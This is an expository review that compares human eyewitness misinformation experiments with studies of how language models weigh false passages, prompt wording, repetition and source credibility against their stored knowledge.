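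Li and colleagues (2025; also described by Fouilhé and colleagues) found that memory heads and context heads can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. Adjusting a single head therefore may not reliably push a model towards either source, and the effects of adjusting several heads may not add up as they would in a simple vote. One possible explanation is that a head has a more general job, such as retrieving whatever earlier layers have attached to the word "Poland". Whether it retrieves Warsaw or London would then depend on how those layers had processed the passage. In that case, "memory head" would describe a head's behaviour on one set of prompts rather than a permanent function.

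The location of the stored facts is also uncertain. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced factual recall and found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network process the subject, while the answer forms mainly in later layers. In the 31-model replication, the memorised and context answers likewise separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. But Augenstein reports that her group could remove most feed-forward neurons (the individual units in these layers) without significantly changing predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that feed-forward layers store most knowledge. Her group suggests that the weights of the attention heads may hold much of it. I also think the model may store facts redundantly, in which case removing many copies would do little harm and would not show where the knowledge is.

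### Which human account fits a model?

A false passage does not overwrite the model's stored answer, which rules out destructive updating. A model that follows the passage still stores the original answer but gives the passage's answer instead, as the coexistence account describes. It remains unclear how the passage's answer prevails. The passage might only add support for London, much as a witness might remember both signs and go along with the questionnaire. It might also interfere with the recall of Warsaw, which would be closer to the impaired retrieval that Belli and colleagues found. The unstable roles of attention heads and the non-additive effects of interventions are compatible with interference but do not establish it.

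The source-monitoring account transfers less easily, because a model still has the passage in its prompt. Researchers could borrow the paired questions from Belli and colleagues' second experiment and ask a model separately what the passage says and what is true. A model that answers "London" to the first and "Warsaw" to the second can distinguish the passage's claim from the true answer. If the same model had answered "London" to the plain question, it was probably following what it took to be the user's instructions.

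The modified test would check for interference. After a passage stating that the capital of Poland is London, the researcher would offer the model Warsaw and Madrid and measure z_Warsaw − z_Madrid, which excludes London's score. If this difference is 5 with and without the passage, the passage has only added support for London. If it falls to 3 with the passage, the passage has weakened Warsaw relative to Madrid, which it never mentioned. The model's probabilities would show this drop even if the model chose Warsaw every time, so guessing would not hide half the effect as it does with people. The researcher would still need to vary the third city and the wording, since a passage could favour one wrong answer over another by chance.

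It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a language model. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) uses a fairly similar format, giving models a false passage and then a multiple-choice question. But it reports the memorization ratio, which compares the stored answer with the suggested one, as the standard test does. A low ratio could come from added support for the false answer, weaker recall of the true one, or both.

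*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) uses other tasks from human memory research. In one, models studied a list of 32 to 40 facts pairing people with places, then had to tell the studied pairs from rearranged ones. They did worse on longer lists. With the list fixed at 32 pairs, they also did worse when a person or place appeared in more of them, which psychologists call the fan effect. Competing associations made facts harder to recognise even though the whole list remained in the prompt. But all the competing facts came from the context, so the task leaves open whether a passage can interfere in the same way with a fact stored in the weights.

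## How often does context win, and why do studies disagree?

Two of the best-known experiments seem to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models often kept the answer they had learned. In 2023, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that ChatGPT had invented, and most models followed them almost every time. Other researchers have since varied the passage, the wording of the question and the task, and some of these changes moved the result by more than 50 percentage points.

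### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, an early Google language model, to answer people's search queries, with one retrieved passage for each query. When they swapped the answer in the passage, the substitute rarely made up more than half of the model's answers. The model kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and in up to 75% when they trained it on questions about news articles instead. Many replies matched neither answer. In a sample of 40 of these, nearly half contained an answer that was not in the passage. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

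The result depended heavily on whether the model had seen the questions in training. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on queries from the training set but only 1.5% on new queries whose answers were not in that set. The second figure is hard to interpret because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, questions with very low ratios include some whose original answer the model may never have known.

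Training with a single passage per question also mattered, because that passage often lacked the answer, and training on unhelpful passages rewards a model less for using them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios below 3.6% on the same set of queries for a model trained with several passages per question.

Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, without training them on the questions. They gave the same models both kinds of passage, so differences between models cannot explain the contrast in results. With swapped names, the models often kept their stored answers, much as T5 had. One such passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", although it was instructed to use the passage.

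The models rarely kept their stored answers when the prompt contained two invented passages. On questions about people, places and works, the memorization ratio (how often a model gave its stored answer rather than the passages' answer) ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for Google's PaLM2. It was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Since the models almost never chose "uncertain" on these questions, ChatGPT gave the invented answer about 96% of the time and GPT-4 about 90%. The ratios varied more on a second set of true-or-false questions that required several steps of reasoning, where ChatGPT's was 2.6% and Vicuna-7B's was 44.9%.

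Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. After the swap, the passage about London still mentions the USA and the Washington Monument, which both point to Washington, so it supports both answers, while an invented passage supports only one. Grammar is probably not the main problem, since Longpre and colleagues judged the replacement grammatical in 84% of a sample of their own passages, compared with 98% for the unaltered text.

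But an invented passage may also repeat the false answer more often than a swapped one does, and give more reasons for it. In another test, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its stored answer and one invented passage against it. ChatGPT chose the invented answer 56.7% of the time. When the researchers cut the invented passage down to just the answer, this fell to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage down in the same way made almost no difference. So elaboration mattered much more for the invented answer than for the one the model already had.

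The number and order of passages also matter. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% with two invented passages, 65.4% with one invented and one supporting passage, and 50.3% with two invented passages and one supporting. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. ChatGPT slightly favored whichever passage came first. A study that used only one order could therefore find that Llama2-7B usually keeps its stored answer or that it usually follows the invented passage, depending on the order used.

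### Thirty-one models and one false sentence

Fouilhé and colleagues used a much shorter text, a single false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. The sentence contains no clue to Warsaw except the word "Poland", so leftover detail cannot explain why a model would ignore the sentence. They tested 31 models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters.

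The models gave the stored answer 24% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely with the kind of fact. The last column below is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if a larger model always gave its stored answer more often than a smaller one.

| Kind of fact | Prompts | Average rate of stored answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
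| Athletes' sports | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book authors | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founders | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Official languages | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |

Larger models gave their stored answer more often for all six kinds of fact. This is partly because they have more stored answers, while many of the smaller models had stored none of the book authors. Capitals and languages are a fairer test, because nearly all but the smallest models have stored them, and the correlation with size is weakest there. Even so, Longpre and colleagues saw a similar trend in T5, whose memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. There are exceptions within families, such as Pythia, whose larger models followed the context more on company headquarters.

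The differences between models largely disappeared when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same false claim. With the single sentence, models gave the context's answer in 39% to 94% of cases. The passage raised the rate in all 31 models, and 27 of them reached 90% to 97%. Qwen3-Base-8B rose from the lowest rate, 39%, to 97%. The four models that stayed below 90% were the smallest Pythia model, at 82%, and three instruction-tuned Ministral models, at 71% to 76%. These results agree well with Xie and colleagues' result, although the models and facts were different.

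It is less clear which feature of the passage is responsible, because repetition alone can have a similar effect. Writing the false sentence twice raised the rate to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, and a passage claiming that London is Poland's capital is likely to name London more than once.

Even irrelevant text can change the outcome. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B's context-following rate rose from 29% to 93%. The rate was only 41% when the biology came first and the false sentence came right before the question, which is odd because one would expect the most recent statement to have the most influence. The boost did not extend reliably to other model families. The same filler lowered the rate by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3.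 In the Pythia models, filler made of true statements about other capitals usually weakened the false statement's influence.

Some apparent context-following may be little more than copying. When the researchers changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-12B preferred London in 9% of cases, down from 51%. The smallest Pythia model preferred the named city 97% of the time with the "not" and 96% without it. Its high rate therefore doesn't show that it had accepted a claim about Poland, because it favoured the city in the prompt whether or not the sentence called it the capital.

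### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues found the largest swings when they kept the false sentence the same and reworded what followed it. Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer in 0.0% of cases with the standard "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", 71.0% with the plain continuation "The capital of Poland is", and 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1% with the standard question to 95.2% with "Of course".

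Pythia's swings grew with model size, from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, while GPT-2's were only 7 to 16 points. Larger models may swing more because they have learned more about where each phrasing normally occurs. A passage followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the passage, while "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they say it is unclear which features of the language cause the variation.

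A swing of 95 points may also make the change inside the model look larger than it is. The rate depends only on which answer is ahead for each prompt, not on the margin. Suppose the stored answer's lead over the false one, in log-odds, follows a bell curve across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If the average lead is −2.0, the stored answer wins about 2% of the time. If it is +1.7, the stored answer wins about 95% of the time. A uniform shift of 3.7 would account for all of Qwen3-32B's swing, and half that would be enough if the leads were half as spread out. But a shift in the average lead from −8 to −5 would leave the rate near zero. Rates close to 0% or 100% can therefore hide real changes, which is one reason to measure the log-odds directly.

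These figures come from text completions of at most ten tokens, without the formatting that chat products add around a user's message. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the prompts identical to compare base models with instruction-tuned ones. The ten-token limit left reasoning models no room to write out the intermediate steps they normally produce. The rates might be quite different when users ask a chatbot the same questions.

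### Copying, reading and remembering

The prompts so far don't specify whether the model should follow the context. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, made this explicit by building several tasks from the same conflicts. They began with questions that have two or more documented answers. For each model, they kept the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other, and treated the accepted answer as its stored one.

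Each question came with three kinds of passage. The first agreed with the model's stored answer, the second plausibly contradicted it by supporting a different documented answer, and the third was rewritten by GPT-4o to be implausible. For example, if a model's stored answer was that boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to an alien dance party. Most rewrites were probably less far-fetched, since GPT-4o was instructed to avoid anything resembling science fiction. The example in its instructions had the US Navy adopting a torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed.

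In the simplest task, the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. Contradictions between the passage and the model's stored knowledge made little difference, and the five open-weight models did better with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with what they had stored. They could evidently find the relevant sentence even when it was implausible.

The next two tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. The model was told to use only the passage in one task, and to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge in the other. The table shows the percentage of the open-weight models' answers that were correct under each task's instructions.

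| Model | Passage only: agreeing | Passage only: plausible | Passage only: implausible | Memory only: agreeing | Memory only: plausible | Memory only: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
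| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its stored answer, whether the task called for using the passage or stored knowledge. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its stored answer. When told to ignore the passage, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with plausible contradictions, but only to 71.8% with implausible ones.

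On the memory task, plausible contradictions lowered scores more than implausible ones in all six models. The effect was not consistent on the passage-only task, where implausible claims were harder for some models and easier for others. OLMo2-13B's results on that task mean little, because it scored about as well as random guessing even when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge.

Another reason for caution is that sources disagree on the questions used, so the stored answers may be less firm than a stored fact such as the capital of Poland. The number of questions also ranged from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, which makes the models' results hard to compare. Sun and colleagues reported that the pattern held when they varied the force of the instructions. But in their detailed figures, Mistral-7B did better on the passage-only task with contradicting passages than with agreeing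 ones at every level of force, the reverse of the main result. Stronger wording did not reliably improve scores either, and it lowered OLMo2-7B's average from 45% to 31%.

They also compared two ways of strengthening a plausible contradiction, adding an explanation of why the new answer was right or repeating the original passage until it was about as long. The explanation raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 70.2% to 85.5%, but cut its score on the memory task from 25.7% to 4.1%. Across models, repetition raised passage-only scores about as much and lowered memory scores less. This result and the effect of doubling a sentence in Pythia suggest that repetition explains some of what researchers have attributed to coherence or good argument.

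Finally, using a language model as a grader can distort the scores. Many researchers have one grade free-text answers, and grading against a supplied answer key is itself a passage-only task. In one case, the key for a question about toothache was "Yes", meaning that home treatment was possible. The answer matched the key but repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. In a sample of 50 answers, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Errors like the one in the toothache case would tend to make studies underestimate how often models follow false passages.

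### Obvious errors and noticing them

People also resist some contradictions much better than others. In *Reactions to Blatantly Contradictory Information* (1979), Loftus showed people slides of a thief stealing a red wallet and later gave some of them an account that described it as brown. Nearly everyone had noticed the colour, and almost no one accepted that it was brown. The obvious error also made people more resistant to subtler false details in the same account.

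A brown wallet is plausible, though, and the error was blatant only because people clearly remembered a red one. Sun and colleagues' implausible passages conflict with general knowledge about the world, whatever the model has stored about the particular question. A researcher could vary conflict with specific memory and conflict with general knowledge independently for a witness, but the two overlap for a model because its stored answer and its general knowledge both come from training. The closest match to the wallet is probably a plausible but false answer that contradicts a strongly stored one.

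Models have resisted nonsensical context inconsistently. Longpre and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer of the wrong type, such as an organisation where the passage needed a date. On familiar questions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number. It repeated the wrong-type answer more often when the original answer was a name. How far a false number is from the true one is a separate question. Because these experiments falsified one answer at a time, they also cannot show whether an obvious error makes a model rely less on the rest of the passage, as it did with Loftus's participants.

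Psychologists explain the human result by discrepancy detection, the idea that misleading information is more likely to change what people report if they don't notice, as they read it, that it conflicts with their memory. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus tested this in *Discrepancy Detection and Vulnerability to Misleading Postevent Information* (1986). People who read the misleading account slowly resisted it better than fast readers, whether they read slowly by habit or because the researchers had asked them to. Slow readers were also more likely to notice a discrepancy.

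The closest a model comes to slow reading is writing out its reasoning before it answers. Fouilhé and colleagues limited output to ten tokens, which left no room for this. Sun and colleagues had their models explain themselves before choosing an option, and contradictions still did considerable harm. The researchers did not measure whether the explanations mentioned the conflict.

Two of their other tasks come closer to testing detection, because the model had to give both answers. In the first, it had to combine its own knowledge with one passage that contradicted it. None of the five open-weight models chose exactly the two right options more than 2.1% of the time when the contradiction was plausible, but they did so in 6% to 14% of cases when it was implausible. Models were therefore more likely to report both sides when the contradiction was more obvious, as the human account would predict,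 but they still rarely did so. A model could also fail by noticing the conflict and deciding that only one answer was right.

In the second task, the prompt contained both an agreeing and a contradicting passage. All six models scored 2 to 13 points higher when the contradiction was implausible. *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (2025), an earlier version of the same work by Sun, Bai and Dredze, reported the opposite for three of these models, with accuracy at least 10 points higher when the contradiction was plausible, so the direction of this effect is doubtful. The scores themselves are more informative. They use F1, which combines the share of chosen options that are right with the share of right options chosen. A model that always chooses one of the two right answers and nothing else scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 67%. None of the six did noticeably better than that, even though the prompt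 contained both answers.

### What a single rate can mean

A context-following rate describes a model under one set of conditions, and the ranking of two models can depend on the wording of the prompt. With the standard question about capitals, GPT-2 XL kept its stored answer about 31% of the time and Qwen3-14B almost never did, so the older and much smaller model looked more resistant to false context. With "Of course" in the prompt, Qwen3-14B kept its stored answer 95% of the time. The ranking must have reversed, because no change of wording moved any GPT-2 model by more than 16.4 points, which would put GPT-2 XL at about 47% at most.

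For the same reason, a rate measured with invented passages or one-line falsehoods does not predict how a model will respond to real retrieved documents, or to a claim presented after it has already answered. A high rate also does not show that the model accepted the claim. It may have been following instructions, copying a name, or answering a question it had no stored knowledge about.

Differences within one design are more trustworthy. When the same model gets the same questions and only the passage changes, any change in the rate can be attributed to the passage, even if several of its features changed at once. Invented passages won more often than swapped ones in the models Xie and colleagues tested, and the fluent passage won more often than the single sentence in all 31 models Fouilhé and colleagues tested. A comparison with people should use differences like these, such as how far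 a warning moves the result within each experiment, because the overall rates would mostly reflect the materials.

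## Does a credible source make misleading information more persuasive?

An impartial bystander's account of a crash deserves more belief than the account of the driver who caused it. People and models that use credibility well should give reliable sources more influence than unreliable ones. They should also give each source the right amount of influence, which is none for a source no better than guessing. A person or a model could favor the more reliable source and still give both sources the wrong amount of influence. Human experiments have mostly tested only whether reliable sources have more influence, because nobody can say how often an invented bystander is right. With models, researchers can state a source's accuracy in the prompt and calculate how far the answer should move.

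### The lawyer, the driver and the bystander

Loftus and colleagues put their false details in a questionnaire with no stated author. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, pointed out that this is unusual, because listeners normally know who is speaking and can guess what the speaker wants. A witness in court, for example, has good reason to doubt a lawyer who was not at the scene.

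In their first experiment, 106 students watched six slides of a staged collision and then answered 13 questions about it. For one group, four of the questions each assumed the presence of an object that was not in the slides. One asked whether the bushes on the corner could have blocked a driver's view. A control group got neutral versions, such as whether "anything" could have blocked the view. A third group got the misleading questions with a note saying that they came from the lawyer for the driver of Car A, which hit the other car. Two days later, all the students said whether they had seen each of the four objects.

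The control group falsely reported an average of 0.43 of the four objects. The average was 0.94 when the misleading questions had no named source, but only 0.54 when they came from the lawyer.

In the second experiment, 111 high school students saw the same slides, read an account of the accident given to a policeman, and took the test straight afterwards. When a bystander's account mentioned three things that were not in the slides, students falsely reported an average of 1.11 of them. When the same details came from the driver of Car A, the average was 0.78. It was 0.58 in the control group, which read a bystander's account that mentioned none of them.

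Neither doubtful source produced significantly more false reports than the control condition, and Dodd and Bradshaw concluded that a suspect source cancels the effect. Their averages support only the weaker claim that it reduces the effect. In the first experiment, the odds ratio was about 2.6 for the questions with no source and 1.3 for the lawyer's questions, a 72% smaller effect in log-odds. In the second, it was about 2.5 for the bystander's account and 1.5 for the driver's, a 57% smaller effect. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

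The lawyer's note also told students to consider the source of the questions, so it was partly a warning. The second experiment left out that instruction, and its results suggest that a doubtful source can reduce false reports without it. Mentioning a lawyer might also make people reluctant to say "yes" to anything. But the lawyer's group said "yes" to an average of 2.91 of six objects that were in the slides, compared with 3.00 in the control group, so any general caution must have been slight.

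A source can also lack credibility because it is ignorant. Smith and Ellsworth reported in 1987 that misleading questions caused errors when people assumed the questioner knew about the crime, but not when they assumed the questioner knew nothing about it. In both respects, less credible sources influence witnesses' answers less, as they should.

### Forgetting the source

Dodd and Bradshaw thought that people discount a doubtful claim as they read it. If they do, it should not matter whether they later forget who made it. On the first questionnaire, the lawyer's group had already given slightly fewer "yes" answers to the misleading questions than the group with no named source, though the difference fell just short of significance.

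The sleeper effect, in which a message from a doubtful source becomes more persuasive over time, suggests that a source's credibility matters. In a 1998 memory experiment, people saw slides containing four critical objects and then read a narrative that misdescribed two of them. The researchers told some people that the narrator was a four-year-old boy and others that it was a memory psychologist. People who were told it was the boy falsely recognised more of the suggested objects after a month than after ten minutes. Among those told it was the psychologist, false recognition was high at both times.

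The likely explanation is that people remembered the object but no longer connected it with the boy. Another explanation, from research on persuasion, is that doubt about the source fades faster than the message. In either case, people took in the boy's details and could discount them only while they remembered a reason to. Doubting the source therefore protects a witness for a limited time, and the two days in Dodd and Bradshaw's first experiment may have been too short to show this.

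A language model has no obvious counterpart to this forgetting, because the name of the source stays in the prompt along with the claim.

### Repetition and the number of witnesses

People might also find a claim more credible when several witnesses make it. Experiments with groups of witnesses have found greater conformity, but each extra witness usually repeated the false detail, so it is unclear whether conformity increased because there were more sources or more repetitions.

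*Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested repetition and the number of sources separately, following a design that Foster and colleagues introduced in 2012. In the first of two experiments, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three witness interviews. Some students read each false detail once and others read it three times. Independently, the cover pages attributed the interviews to either one witness or three. The students then chose between the true and false versions of each detail.

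In the first experiment, accuracy on misdescribed details was 56% after one exposure and 46% after three. It was 49% with one witness and 52% with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers worried that a number on a cover page was too easy to overlook, so in the second experiment 268 students watched the interviews on video, with three women who looked and sounded different. Accuracy was again almost the same with one witness (58%) and three (57%), while repetition lowered it from 61% to 54%. The repetition effect was not significant in another comparison from that experiment, in which the single mentions were spread over all three interviews.

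O'Donnell and colleagues then pooled the available results. Across 19 comparisons from 12 studies, repeating misinformation increased its effect by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). Across eight comparisons, the number of sources had an effect of −0.01 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.15). All eight come from their own work and the 2012 study, which used nearly the same design and shared two authors. An older experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza did find more errors when the repetitions came in different media (print, audio and video) than when they came in one. But its participants also had to say where each detail came from, which may have made them think about sources more.

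The usual explanation is fluency, meaning how easily a claim comes to mind. Repetition makes a claim more fluent whoever repeats it, and people tend to take fluency as a sign that a claim is true or that others agree with it. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, people who read the same opinion three times from one member of a focus group thought that more of the group shared it, even though each statement had that member's name attached.

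### Which sources models prefer

Early work on language models only partly addressed source credibility. In 2023, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* reported an authority bias in models that are now several generations old. In 2024, Wan and colleagues examined what kinds of evidence convince models, but varied the relevance and style of the evidence and did not compare sources.

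Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, directly compared how different sources influence 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented all the material, including the sources, so that the models' stored knowledge would not affect the result. Each prompt contained two tables describing the same fictional person, building, event or other entity. The tables disagreed on one attribute, such as a person's nationality, and the model chose between the two values. The 7,440 pairs of tables came with four types of source: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

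A model may prefer one value for reasons unrelated to its source, so the researchers measured how much the source labels changed its answer:

SP = P(A with source labels) − P(A without source labels)

P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in table A. Suppose P(A) is 55% without labels and 70% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. The source preference, SP, is then 15 percentage points in favour of the agency. The researchers also showed the model every pair of tables in both orders to cancel out the effect of position.

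All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked as having no source. Eleven gave more weight to both government and newspapers than to individuals or social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers also carried more weight. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

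The ranking broke down when a claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against tables from social media users and measured how far each arrangement moved the source preference:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
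| One table that names two users as its source | 6.2 points |

Every model preferred the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even if both came from the same user, but still preferred the government's claim when a single table named two users. A second copy of the text added around 30 points, while a second source added only about 4 to 6. This closely resembles the human result, although fluency may not be the cause in models.

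For at least one model, the source had a much smaller effect than repetition. Gemma-3-4B favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points before any repetition, while a second copy of the social media table shifted its answers by 33.2 points. Telling models to assess their sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to answer as if each table had appeared only once, which, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition to 7.2 points.

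Because the facts are invented, these experiments show which source a model follows when it has no stored answer, not whether a government agency would persuade it that the capital of Poland is London. They also don't establish how strong the preference should be. Schuster and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which sources a model should trust, since institutions can be wrong and individuals right.

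### A professor, a friend and a dog

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions with four options, which a model could draw on stored knowledge to answer. After each question, the researchers added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", then asked what the model thought. In other versions, they attributed the opinion to "my friend" or "my dog". The researchers chose the suggested option without regard to whether it was correct.

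They tested three small models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, on 800 questions each, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. A single answer reveals little about how strongly a model leans towards an option, so they sampled each condition 500 times per question (200 for SmolLM3) and counted how often the model chose the suggested option.

The results fit a simple formula. If a model chooses an option with probability p when it has no hint, then with a hint towards that option the probability is

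p′ = p·e^Δ / (1 − p + p·e^Δ)

Here Δ is the shift in log-odds, and it has two parts:

Δ = α + η

The first part, α, depends only on the source and is larger for a professor than for a dog. The second part, η, depends only on the question and the suggested option. It accounts for models being easier to sway on some questions than on others, and it averages zero across questions.

In Qwen, the average shift was 3.86 for the professor and 2.40 for the dog. If the model would choose option C 20% of the time without a hint, a shift of 2.40 raises this to 73%, and a shift of 3.86 raises it to 92%. The other three options split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

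Guo and colleagues checked each part of this description. The average shift was roughly the same whether the model originally chose the option 10% or 90% of the time. Questions on which the dog had a large influence were also those on which the friend did, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89, so responses to two sources helped to predict the response to the third. Including η reduced the prediction error to between a quarter and about a third of the error from using only the source's average strength.

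Credibility again had the expected effect, since the professor influenced answers more than the friend or the dog did in all three models. But most of the effect came from naming an option at all, regardless of the source. The dog had almost exactly as much influence as the friend, and in both Qwen and Gemma it shifted answers over 60% as much as the professor did (2.08 against 3.42 in Gemma).

### How far a source should move an answer

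To find how much a source should sway a model, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. They described a predictor that gives the correct answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. They then reported that the predictor had chosen, say, option D.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how much this should matter. If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the predictor names D with probability (1 − r)/3. The log-odds of D should therefore shift by the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities:

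Δ = log(3r / (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, the predictor is guessing, so the shift should be zero. Below 25%, its choice is evidence against D, so the shift should be negative. At 0%, D is certainly wrong. The table compares these values with the average shifts in the two models.

| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Gemma 4-E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
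| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Both models moved strongly towards a predictor's answers when the predictor was guessing, and even when it was always wrong. Qwen chose the always-wrong predictor's option 49% of the time without a hint and 79% of the time after learning that the predictor is never right.

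Between 5% and 95%, the shift should grow by 5.89, but it grew by only 1.46 in Qwen (about 25% of the correct amount) and 0.40 in Gemma (about 7%). At 95%, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right, while Gemma's was less than half of what it should have been. Gemma therefore gave far too much weight to the 5% source and too little to the 95% source.

One could object that people rarely mention a prediction unless they think it matters, so a model might reasonably treat the mention as a clue. This could justify some shift at 25%, but a shift is harder to defend at 0%, where the description rules the option out.

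The models could move away from an option when directly told to in the prompt. When a professor thought the answer was not C, for example, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models had difficulty working out that a suggestion from a very inaccurate source is evidence against the suggested answer.

Guo and colleagues also attributed hints to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, which is the closest match to Dodd and Bradshaw's lawyer, though much blunter. The average shift was 0.44 in both models, about 80% smaller than the shift for hints attributed to the dog. In the human experiments, a biased source removed 57% to 72% of the influence. The materials and baselines differed, so the similarity is only rough, but distrust removed most of the effect in both cases, and the averages suggest that some of it remained. In their written reasoning, the models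 sometimes rejected the suggestion because of its source and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

In the last of these tests, the hint appeared inside a mock web page of questions and answers, which made the dog's opinion more influential in Gemma (3.18, up from 1.91) but not in Qwen. The researchers then added a sentence before the page saying that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. This warning removed about half of the influence in each case. The professor's influence fell from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma, while the dog's fell from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma. Nearly all the suggested options in this test were wrong, so the models would have done better to ignore the page altogether.

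Training may explain why a useless source still has influence. Guo and colleagues trained a very small model on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one uninformative. They then rewarded the model for choosing whatever option a hint suggested. Afterwards, the uninformative source also had a substantial influence, though less than the informative one. Such a reward can therefore produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

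### Larger models

The models in those tests had 2 to 4 billion parameters. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question came with a line saying that someone thought a certain answer was right. For the medical questions, this person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

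The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong suggestion from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, and one from a physician lowered it by 35.6. The physician's errors also made the model more confident in its answers. A correct suggestion from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, but a correct one from the student lowered it by 12.7, more than a wrong one did. If anything, the model avoided the student's answers, whereas the smaller models did not avoid the dog's.

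Other results were less consistent. Qwen-2.5-14B became 21 points more accurate on another set of medical questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues read each model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting it write anything first. This probably handicapped the reasoning models, one of which scored about 26% on four-option questions with no endorsement. Their finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible is therefore weak evidence about models that have time to reason. Guo and colleagues also mention a study by Wang and colleagues in which a source's expertise had little effect.

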